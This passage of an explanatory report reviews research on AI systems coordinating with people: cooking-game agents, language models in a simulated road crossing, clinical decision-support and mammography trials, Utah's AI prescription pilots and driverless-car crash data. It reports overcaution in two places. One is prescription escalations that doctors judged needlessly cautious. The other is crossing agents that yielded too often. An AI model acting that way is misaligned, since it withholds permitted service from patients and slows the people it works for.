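Later researchers gave agents more varied partners to practise with. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies of each at early, middle and late stages. A new agent then learns to work with all the copies, including the half-trained ones, which stand in for less skilled people.

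Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trained AI partners to follow deliberately different conventions. They tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. One agent beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner, but the difference was only just statistically significant.

Practising with many partners doesn't help an agent if they all have the same preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, even though this takes longer. An agent that has practised only with partners who make onion soup spoils the tomato soup. It follows its reward correctly, but the reward doesn't account for the other cook's preferences.

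Another approach, which Carroll and colleagues had suggested, was to train a single agent in many kitchens so that it could not rely on habits that suited only one. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did this with self-play in randomly generated kitchens. Their agent cooperated better with people than agents trained with a population of partners did.

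Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens in their agent's training. They also trained it to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which requires some prediction of what the partner will do. When 73 people played with six agents in two kitchens, their agent scored highest and people rated it the most adaptable. It had not trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other five had trained in them.

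Agents trained without any human data can therefore work much better with people than the self-play agents of 2019. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested agents with 40 people, the agents still generally scored lower with people than with other AI agents. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) found that pairs of people improved from game to game as they worked out a shared strategy. When a person played with an AI agent, the agent could play from the start, but the pair's performance stayed level.

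Average scores can also hide strange failures. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including the one trained with the human model. Even in the simplest kitchen, if a person left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

### A crossing controlled from a keyboard

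A crossing is a harder test of coordination than a kitchen because both parties want to go first. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. The pedestrian and vehicle move along fixed, straight paths that cross at right angles, and each player uses two keys to speed up or slow down. The rules give neither priority, and a game lasts about six seconds.

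Each player starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, until the 50 are gone. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. After a collision, the pedestrian's score is −150 and the vehicle's is −100. These payoffs resemble those in the crossing game analyzed earlier, but here each player can see and respond to the other's speed.

In the balanced starting position, the pedestrian and the vehicle would reach the crossing point at the same moment, so at least one has to adjust. If the pedestrian accelerates for one second and the vehicle holds its speed, the pedestrian crosses safely and ends with about 83 points, while the vehicle keeps its 50. If both accelerate, they lose points and may still collide.

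Yang and colleagues recruited 96 people, who played in groups of three. In each round, two of them played each other and the third played a simple program, and nobody knew who their opponent was. This setup made it harder to develop an understanding with one partner. The experiment produced 3,456 games between people.

The researchers then tested five small language models at 6,924 moments from these games when a player had sped up, slowed down or held steady. At each moment, the model took over from that player for two seconds and chose a target speed every half second, while the opponent repeated the recorded movements. A neural network trained on the human games estimated how likely the model was to collide with the opponent and how likely it was to cross first.

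With only a neutral description of the task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick ran a higher risk of collision than the people they replaced, and were no more likely to cross first. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite also ran a higher risk of collision, but crossed first more often than people did. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than people but crossed first less often. Asking the models to predict the opponent's next move before choosing their own made little difference. Telling them to fear a collision more than they wanted to succeed reduced the risk but made them give way too often.

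### Three principles from successful crossings

Yang and colleagues sorted the human games by the two players' combined score and compared the best with the worst to find out what the models were missing. They identified three principles, turned them into measures, and wrote them into a new prompt.

| Principle | Measure | What the prompt tells the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome predictability** | How uncertain the result is, added up over the game | If the total passes 5.27, act clearly to break the deadlock |
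| **Value alignment** | The sum of both players' social value orientation, as angles | Keep the sum near 90°: speed up if both are yielding, slow down if both are pushing |
| **Advantage awareness** | Starting positions and speeds, and the collision penalties | Accelerate early if you start with an advantage; later, be more assertive as the vehicle and more cautious as the pedestrian |

Outcome predictability uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The neural network estimates the probability *p* of each of three outcomes (pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision), and the uncertainty at that moment is:

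*h* = −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*

If all three outcomes are equally likely, *h* is 1.58. If one outcome has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, *h* is 0.57. In the best games, *h* fell quickly because one player soon made it clear who would go first. If the outcomes stayed equally likely, the running total would pass 5.27 after a little over three seconds.

Social value orientation is a measure from psychology of how much weight a person gives to someone else's gains compared with their own. An angle of 0° means that the person cares only about their own gains, and 90° means that they care only about the other's. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people to divide money. Yang and colleagues instead inferred it from movement, so that a player who is going faster than average counts as more selfish:

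*θ* = arctan(reward to the other / reward to self)

In a good crossing, one player pushes and the other yields, perhaps at 20° and 70°, and the two angles add up to 90°. In games that ended in a collision, the sum stayed below 90°. However, the sum is also 90° when both players are at 45° and neither has yielded. They could be approaching the crossing at the same moderate pace and about to collide.

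Advantage awareness can settle such cases by giving players a reason to take different roles. In the human games, the player who started closer or faster usually went first. When the start was balanced, the vehicle tended to go first. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a car-first convention was slightly easier to start.

The new prompt improved the balance between safety and progress in all five models. DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama now had a lower estimated risk of collision than people while crossing first about as often. But the network that estimated this risk also supplied the uncertainty figures in the prompt, so the models were working partly from predictions made by the network used to evaluate them. Real games would be needed to test whether the improvement was genuine.

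### The live games

Language models respond too slowly to play a six-second game, so Yang and colleagues used distillation, in which a small, fast network learns to copy a larger model's decisions. They trained four such networks on DeepSeek's decisions, one for each prompt, and people in the live test played against these networks rather than DeepSeek itself.

In the test, 24 new participants each played 72 games, 18 against each network. The researchers told them that opponents were assigned as in the original experiment, in which most opponents were people. But every opponent was an AI agent, and none of the participants suspected this.

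The network based on the three principles achieved a combined score nearly four times that of the network with the neutral prompt, 51% higher than that of the network prompted to predict the opponent's move, and 43% higher than that of the human pairs. But its combined score was only 12% higher than that of the network prompted to avoid risk. The scores below are estimated from the percentages in the paper and the average of 68 points that people earned against the norm-based network.

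| Opponent | AI agent's score | Person's score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three principles** | 52 | 68 | 120 |
| **Avoid risk** | 47 | 60 | 107 |
| **Predict the opponent's move** | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| **Neutral description** | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| **Another person** | – | 42 each | 84 |

The network that predicted its opponent earned almost as much as the norm-based one, but the people who played it earned less than half as much. A developer who looked only at the agent's own score would have missed this difference.

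The comparison with the cautious network is the most useful one for safety. The cautious network's prompt differs from the neutral description by only one sentence, yet the network achieved most of the improvement. The value of the remaining 12% depends on how the game penalizes collisions. A collision leaves the pair with −250 points, about twice the size of what they would earn in a good game. On a street, a collision would be far worse relative to a few seconds' delay than it is in the game. If the norm-based network collided even slightly more often than the cautious one, a realistic penalty could put the cautious one ahead. The scores don't show which network collided less.

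The comparison isn't quite fair either. The norm-based prompt included each player's social value orientation, the running total of uncertainty and whether the model's starting position gave it an advantage. The other prompts gave only positions, speeds and arrival times. All four networks received the same raw information in the live games, but the norm-based one was copying decisions that DeepSeek had made with the extra information. Some of its lead may come from better measurements rather than from the norms. A fairer test would give every prompt the same figures and vary only the advice.

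In the original experiment, which provides the human baseline, Yang and colleagues paid participants by rank, and the highest-ranked received twice as much as the lowest. This rewarded people for beating others and gave them less reason to help an opponent score well, so it may have lowered the combined score of human pairs.

### Which principles mattered

Yang and colleagues removed principles from the prompt to see which ones were needed. With replayed opponents, each principle reduced the estimated collision risk on its own, and all three together reduced it most. The advantage awareness principle contributed least, and adding it to one of the other two sometimes made no difference.

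Advantage awareness mattered much more when each network played a copy of itself, and networks without it scored lower in these games. Two identical agents in the same position tend to make the same choice, so they both go or both wait unless something distinguishes them. People vary enough that one party often yields anyway, but cars running the same software would need a tie-breaker, which is a good reason to write one down.

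The researchers also tested whether an agent could learn the norms by copying people. They trained four networks on human decisions, one using all the games and the others using increasingly select groups of successful games. None performed as well as the norm-based network, and the one trained only on the best games did worst. Yang and colleagues think this is because its training data included no examples of people recovering from a bad start. It also had fewer examples to learn from, which could explain part of the difference.

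Their conclusion from this, that imitation can't recover the logic of human coordination, is too strong, because these networks played only against other AI agents. It also concerns imitation alone. Carroll and colleagues, and later Cornelisse and colleagues with their half hour of driving data, got good results when they used a model of human behaviour to guide an agent that also learned from its own experience.

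In a further experiment, the researchers wrote the principles into a reward function instead of a prompt. The resulting agent's estimated collision risk settled at about 5%, compared with 15% for an agent rewarded only for the task. But the researchers had also doubled the weight on predicted collisions and added a reward for the two players' joint welfare, so the experiment shows that these rewards together lowered the estimated risk, but not how much the three principles contributed. The agents in this experiment did not play against people either.

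### Whose norms are they?

The players in this game sat at a keyboard and could not be hurt. They saw each other's exact movements and had no other traffic to watch. They could not swerve, and could signal only through their speed. The best games show that an early change of speed can be enough to settle who goes first, at least when both players are watching for it. No vehicle had a light or a display, so the experiment cannot show whether one would have helped.

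The greater limitation is that the experimenters' scoring determined what counted as a good norm. They called a game successful when the combined score was high, then looked for what successful games had in common. A different scoring rule could have produced different principles. For instance, the advice that a vehicle should be more assertive follows from the vehicle's smaller penalty for a collision. Where the law gives pedestrians priority, this advice would encourage cars to take advantage of the people they could injure.

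The three principles also cover only part of what Bicchieri means by a social norm. They describe how people behave when a crossing goes well. Yang and colleagues did not ask whether players thought an opponent ought to give way, or whether they would blame one who didn't. The principles may be closer to a strategy for this game than to norms that people hold each other to.

Finally, the participants believed that they were mostly playing against people. This kept their opinions of AI from affecting the results, but a pedestrian can often see that a car has no driver. Earlier experiments, reviewed in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), suggest that knowing this matters. Algorithms learned to get people to cooperate, but cooperation collapsed as soon as people knew that their partner was a machine.

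### Do people keep to norms with machines?

Karpus and colleagues ran nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 participants. Each participant played a game once for small sums of money and knew whether the other player was a person or an AI agent. The AI agents' choices imitated those of earlier human players.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then share, which gives both players 70, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. 75% of second players shared when the first player was a person, but only 34% did when it was an AI agent.

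| Choice | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust: share after being trusted** | 75% | 34% |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate** | 49% | 36% |
| **Chicken: cooperate** | 69% | 56% |
| **Stag Hunt: cooperate** | 86% | 80% |
| **Reciprocity: return a kindness** | 43% | 22% |

The results don't support one possible explanation, that people expect machines to be selfish. In the Trust game, 79% of second players expected a human partner to cooperate, and 83% expected an AI agent to cooperate. People who had to move first trusted AI agents as readily as they trusted other people.

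The Stag Hunt tests another possible explanation, that people simply want to beat machines, because a player who abandons a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than by cooperating. In that game, the difference in cooperation between human and AI partners was small and not statistically significant. People cooperated less with AI agents mainly when they could profit from doing so. In the Reciprocity game, those who had taken advantage of a kind partner also felt less guilty if the partner was an AI agent.

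In Bicchieri's terms, these people had the empirical expectation that the machine would cooperate, but they seem to have lacked much of the normative pressure to cooperate themselves. Karpus and colleagues point out, for example, that a self-driving car can't give anyone an angry look.

Chicken is the game most like a crossing, in which the worst outcome comes when both players push ahead. The evidence that people exploit AI agents is weaker in Chicken than in the Trust game. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the experiment with different descriptions of the AI agent, more people cooperated in Chicken and the exploitation diminished. They suspect that people were also more cautious and cooperative in general because the repeat took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the Trust game, people still exploited the AI agent, even when told that it earned money for an institution.

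Exploitation also differs somewhat from a failure to coordinate. In this version of Chicken, the players earn 140 points in total if both hold back, and 120 if one pushes ahead. At a crossing, by contrast, it is better for one party to go than for both to wait. If pedestrians always walk because they know that driverless cars will stop, the two sides have a working convention, and the pedestrians are safe as long as the cars do stop. But the cars' passengers may wait a long time. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, warns that driverless cars will cause traffic jams if nobody lets them join the traffic.

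These were single encounters between strangers, so they don't show how people would treat a fleet they met every day. All the participants came from one online labour market, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The AI agent's loss also did not clearly harm anyone, whereas a driverless taxi may have a passenger in it. Seeing that passenger might restore some of the guilt.

*Predicting the Machine* used a repeated Public Goods Game with 794 participants. Each player decides how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone, so each is tempted to let the others pay. Norms of generosity influenced people less when the other players were AI agents. People also made larger errors when predicting what the AI agents would do, and these errors tended to be in the same direction.

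This result can be consistent with the finding that people expect the same cooperation from machines as from people, because the two studies measured different things. Karpus and colleagues compared how many people expected cooperation in a single choice. *Predicting the Machine* measured how far each forecast was from what the AI agents did, round after round. A group's expectations can be reasonable on average even when many of its members are wrong about their own partner.

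The two explanations call for different remedies. A published rule or more consistent behaviour should help if people cooperate less because they can't predict a machine. But if they cooperate less because they feel free to take advantage of it, making it more predictable also makes it easier to exploit, as with a car that always gives way.

In a second study with 314 participants, *Predicting the Machine* described the AI agents either as mechanisms or as having intentions. Describing them as having intentions made people's predictions more accurate and reduced the difference in how they treated AI agents and people. This supports the explanation based on predictability, but a manufacturer should be careful about relying on such a description. People who think of a car as having intentions may expect human judgement from it in situations where it has none. The description also changed only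 people's initial expectations, not how they learned from the agents' behaviour, so it would matter most in someone's first encounters with a driverless car. Later expectations will depend more on how the cars behave, and researchers will have to observe real streets to learn whether people take advantage of that behaviour.

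## Clinical trials of AI working alongside doctors

In medicine, screening programmes and clinics have tried AI systems on large numbers of real patients, so researchers can already observe how people work with them over months of ordinary use. Three large studies differ in who decided how doctors and the AI system would share the work. A Swedish trial of breast screening set this out in its protocol, a German study left it to each radiologist, and a chain of clinics in Nairobi worked it out with its staff.

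### A protocol decides how many doctors look

Two radiologists traditionally read every screening mammogram, but these specialists are in short supply, according to Lund University. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a way to save their time, using an AI system that gives each scan a risk score and marks suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* says that one radiologist reads each scan with a low or intermediate score, and two read each scan with a high score.

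Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to the usual two readers. Because neither the women nor the radiologists chose who went into which group, any difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from how the radiologists read the scans.

With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. But finding more cancers does not prove a benefit, because some of the extra tumours might never have harmed anyone. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. If the new procedure missed dangerous tumours, many of them would later be diagnosed as interval cancers.

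*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the latest results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had planned to count AI support as no worse if the confidence interval ruled out a 20% increase in interval cancers, which it narrowly did. Because the confidence interval also includes no difference, ecancer claims too much when it writes that AI support "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

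The evidence on missed cancers is stronger. Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

This is good evidence that a written rule can divide the work safely. But the rule only sets how many radiologists look at a scan. It doesn't cover what a radiologist should do when the system marks a spot that she considers harmless. Radiologists in the AI group also saw both the risk score and the marks, so the trial can't show which of them helped find the extra cancers.

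### Radiologists choose when to use the AI

The German study, PRAIM, left more to the radiologists' discretion. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each scan independently, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

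The AI system, Vara MG, has two features. The first tags scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist if the system scores them as highly unsuspicious, as it did for 57% of scans. The second, the "safety net", covers the 1.5% of scans that the system scored as highly suspicious. The radiologist first reads the scan without help. If she judges it normal, a warning appears with the suspicious area marked, and she can accept or reject the warning.

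For every scan, each radiologist could choose either the AI-supported viewer or the older software. Eisemann and colleagues counted a scan as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had used the AI viewer.

Some radiologists then developed an unplanned habit of reading the "normal" scans one after another in the AI viewer and switching to the older software for the rest. One reason was that they could not easily display notes from different viewers at the consensus conference. Another was that the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. The habit was partly a convention, since a radiologist who expected her colleagues to use the older viewer had good reason to use it too. It made the conference easier but removed the safety net from the scans most likely to need it. In the control group, 3,140 scans scored high enough for a warning that no radiologist could see.

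It also made the two groups hard to compare, because the scans left for the older software were more likely to show cancer. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. For each scan, they estimated how likely the AI viewer was to be used, based on which radiologists were reading it and whether it had a "normal" tag. They then gave the most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group.

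| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported | Control |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found, raw** | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| **Cancers found, adjusted** | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| **Women recalled, raw** | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| **Women recalled, adjusted** | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the apparent gain in detection, from 8% to almost 18%. It also turns a 16% rise in recalls into a small fall that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with a dummy intervention that could have no effect, and the difference in detection almost disappeared. This is reassuring, but weighting can only correct for recorded differences. If radiologists also switched viewers when a scan looked difficult, the analysis would miss that difference between the groups.

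The gain in detection agrees with the Swedish trial's result, which makes it more believable. More than half of the extra cancers found were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that may never become invasive. PRAIM doesn't yet have figures on interval cancers. Staff of Vara, the company that makes the software, co-wrote the study.

### Building a tool around a clinic's habits

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, started with explicit rules. In 2019 and 2020, it built decision trees into its electronic records to remind clinicians how to treat some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to national guidelines rose from about 40% to over 90%, though Penda was also making other efforts to improve quality. But the trees covered few of the situations clinicians see in a day. Penda later added a language model that gave feedback on request, and clinicians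 used it in only about 60% of visits.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, AI Consult, which checks every visit automatically. When a clinician finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis, the model reviews the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern. Yellow means there is advice that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave the decision unchanged.

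Penda adjusted the tool to fit how its staff worked. In early tests, the feedback came when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and changing it was awkward, so Penda moved the feedback earlier. The model also gave too many red warnings about incomplete medical histories. The warnings were reasonable, but meeting the standard behind them would have changed the clinics' routine too much, so Penda relaxed it.

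From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The 57 clinicians with the tool and the 49 without it handled nearly 40,000 visits in total. The model also ran during visits with the group without the tool, but those clinicians could not see its output. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

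| Type of error | Visits without the tool | Visits with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical history** | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| **Tests** | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| **Diagnosis** | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| **Treatment** | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The relative reductions are for the main study period, which began in March. The shares of visits are calculated from other figures in the paper.

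The physicians rated only what clinicians wrote. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better notes rather than better care, especially for the medical history, where the improvement was largest. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than expected by chance.

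In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the call, and the study was too small to detect an effect of this size. Patients' behaviour may not be a good guide to the quality of their care either, since those who had received inappropriate medicine were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

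OpenAI paid for the study, and the tool ran on its GPT-4o model. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, which also selected the physicians on the panel and helped to analyse and report the results. The panel did not know which visits had used the tool, so OpenAI had less room to influence the ratings, but a repeat by researchers with no stake in the product would be more convincing.

### How clinicians came to act on red warnings

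At the start, in February 2025, the clinicians had the tool and some initial training, but no further encouragement. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved. Clinicians who could see the warnings were hardly more likely to fix the problem than those who could not. Penda checked the warnings and found them mostly sound.

Penda then set out to change what clinicians did. Respected colleagues in each clinic, known as peer champions, explained how they used the tool and coached others. Training sessions went through real cases in which someone had acted on a red warning. Penda told each clinician their rate of unresolved warnings and which tenth of their peers this put them in, and managers praised those who did well. Penda also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicine.

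The share of visits that ended in red fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% in the main period, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6% to 16%.

This looks much like building a norm in Bicchieri's sense. The rankings and champions showed clinicians that others acted on red warnings (the empirical expectation), and the coaching and praise showed them that colleagues and managers thought they should (the normative expectation). Clinicians had to acknowledge a red warning but could then decide how to respond, and this rule hardly changed.

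But only access to the tool was randomized, and no group had the tool without the coaching. During the first month, Penda also improved the prompts and cut the average response time to under three seconds, and clinicians gained experience. Any of these could explain part of the change. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap. Coaching a random half of the clinics would have tested the effect of coaching directly.

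The researchers also didn't ask clinicians what they expected of one another, so the study can't separate a norm from the effect of being watched. A norm should survive if managers stop publishing the rankings. Penda's campaign ran for only seven weeks, and not every clinician improved. The most responsive tenth cut their rate of unresolved warnings from 20% to zero, while the least responsive got worse towards the end.

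Ranking people on a single number also risks encouraging them to improve the number without improving their work, as when teachers' pay depends on test scores. A clinician can sometimes clear a red warning either by treating the patient differently or by rewording the note. The proportion of visits whose first assessment was red also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes, but the clinicians may also have learned to word their notes in ways that avoid red warnings. Removing the tool for a few weeks and observing how the same clinicians treated patients would help to distinguish between these explanations.

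### False reassurance and ignored warnings

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence should have overruled it. To measure it directly, researchers would have to give some doctors wrong advice at random and compare their decisions with those of doctors who received correct advice or none. They can do this safely with written cases but not with patients, and none of the three studies made such a comparison.

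PRAIM provides an indirect estimate of how many cancers radiologists overlooked because the AI had wrongly tagged a scan as "normal". When neither radiologist used the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the system had scored as normal, or about 23 per 100,000. When at least one used it, they found 20 among 154,891, or about 13 per 100,000. If the tag caused the whole difference, it led radiologists to overlook about 16 cancers. The safety net led to the discovery of 204 cancers in the group where at least one radiologist used the viewer.

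These are small, unadjusted counts, and different radiologists contributed different numbers of scans to each group. Radiologists using the AI viewer sent normal-tagged scans to the consensus conference about as often as the others did (5.2% compared with 5.1%), which doesn't suggest that they had stopped looking. But they read these scans in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for scans with neither a tag nor a warning. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias, and suggest that this could help by preventing needless recalls. The safety net, by contrast, shows its warning only after the radiologist has reached her own judgement, so she can't simply adopt the system's.

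Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct warning. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net warnings they saw, slightly more than half. Nobody yet knows how many of those women had cancer, but the researchers plan to follow them for two to three years to find out.

At Penda, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died in the first month of the study. The model had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the display was still unreliable and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged warnings. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the model had produced red warnings that the clinician could not see. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable. They found no case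 in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but the tool missed some errors, including a medicine that was unsafe in early pregnancy.

Too many warnings make people ignore the good ones, which is known as alert fatigue. In one early version of AI Consult, acknowledging a red warning made the model run again, so clinicians who had not finished typing got one pop-up after another. Some warnings were also wrong in ways an experienced clinician would notice, which, if it happens often enough, gives clinicians some reason to dismiss later warnings unread. One clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient vomited everything.

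### Why "the doctor decides" leaves the question open

All three arrangements leave the final decision to a clinician. This rule doesn't specify how the clinician should make that decision, so a doctor could follow it by accepting every warning or by rejecting them all.

The colours at Penda show why a single habit of trust or distrust won't do. The physicians' ratings allow a comparison of how often a visit contained an error, depending on the last colour that the model gave it:

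| Visits with an error | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis** | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| **Treatment** | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
| **Tests** | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

Red warnings about treatment deserved attention, but the panel found about a third of the treatments that stayed red acceptable and about a third of those marked green unacceptable. For tests, the colour gave clinicians almost no information. Clinicians needed to know this to decide how far to rely on each colour, but the screen did not show it.

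The same is true for a radiologist who sees a warning after judging a scan normal. Suppose missing a cancer is as bad as 20 unnecessary follow-up examinations. She should then accept any kind of warning that turns out to be cancer more than once in 21 times. In PRAIM, about one in five of the warnings that radiologists accepted turned out to be cancer. The break-even point for the 1,156 warnings they rejected would be about 55 cancers. If the follow-up finds more, radiologists should have accepted more of those warnings.

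An individual radiologist could not learn from experience alone when to defer to the AI's warnings. The 110 radiologists who used the AI viewer saw an average of about 20 warnings each, and a missed cancer may not come to light for years. Someone has to collect the results across many doctors and turn them into guidance, such as requiring a second opinion before anyone rejects a certain kind of warning. The doctor would still decide, but with a shared standard for when to defer. Remote staff who answer queries from driverless cars need similar guidance, since their answers can be wrong.

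### AI systems with a written list of permitted actions

Utah is testing a different arrangement, in which an AI system may eventually act before any doctor has reviewed the case. The state grants permission through agreements with individual companies, the first of which was with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the system to renew a medicine that a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the list of eligible medicines had about 190 common drugs and excluded pain medicines, ADHD medicines and injected drugs.

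A similar agreement with Legion Health adds a list of reasons to stop. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system must pass the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. These conditions work like the defeaters in the care robot's rules.

The plan is to withdraw the doctors in stages. They review every renewal until the system has handled 250 in a class of drugs, then 10% of cases, and later a random sample. So far, Doctronic's list has mostly governed what the system may recommend. Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors were still reviewing the system's work in the first stage.

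Results from the first five months are encouraging but limited. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved the renewal in 97% of cases, including those where the two doctors disagreed. The system escalated the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31% of these escalations, or about 9% of all requests, too cautious. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. That would save work, but the earlier reviews would then be weaker evidence about the system in use.

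The doctors who reviewed these cases worked for Doctronic and judged each one on the information the AI system had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it failed to ask about something important. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers this problem and examines whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The state has also started an independent review of the results. It had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months of operation, though outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately.

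It remained unsettled who should have a say in writing the list of drugs. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, and 11 of its members asked the state to halt it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The state continued the pilot but removed two drugs from the list and set up a joint working group with the board.

A newer pilot goes further, because the system writes new prescriptions. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering patients in Utah acne treatment based on a face scan and medical history. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the system can choose from only eight creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, a physician must check each prescription before the pharmacy receives it. The system then prescribes for another 400 by itself, and a physician reviews its decisions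 weekly. After that, a physician checks a monthly sample of at least 10%. Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

This is a sensible place to start because the drugs are mild, and their most likely side effects are dryness and peeling. But the stages are too short to reveal rare harm. If none of *n* patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 1.2% after 250 renewals without an incident, and 0.6%, or one in 167, after 500 patients. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a serious incident.

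## What records of driverless cars on public roads show

Utah's prescription pilots are too small to reveal rare harm, but driverless taxis have now driven enough miles for researchers to measure how often most kinds of crash happen. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Researchers can compare its crashes with those of people driving in the same cities, although Waymo and human drivers report crashes under very different rules.

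### How the crash rates compare

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. Until June 2025, this included any physical contact, however slight. By contrast, federal estimates suggest that people don't report roughly a third of injury crashes, and more than half of all crashes, to the police. Comparing raw crash counts would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

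Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles, while human drivers drove 222 billion miles in the same four urban areas. The human figure excludes freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

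In the table, the expected number is how many crashes Waymo would have had at the human rate per mile.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All** | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| **Side impact or angle** | 23 | 59 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| **Waymo hits the car in front** | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
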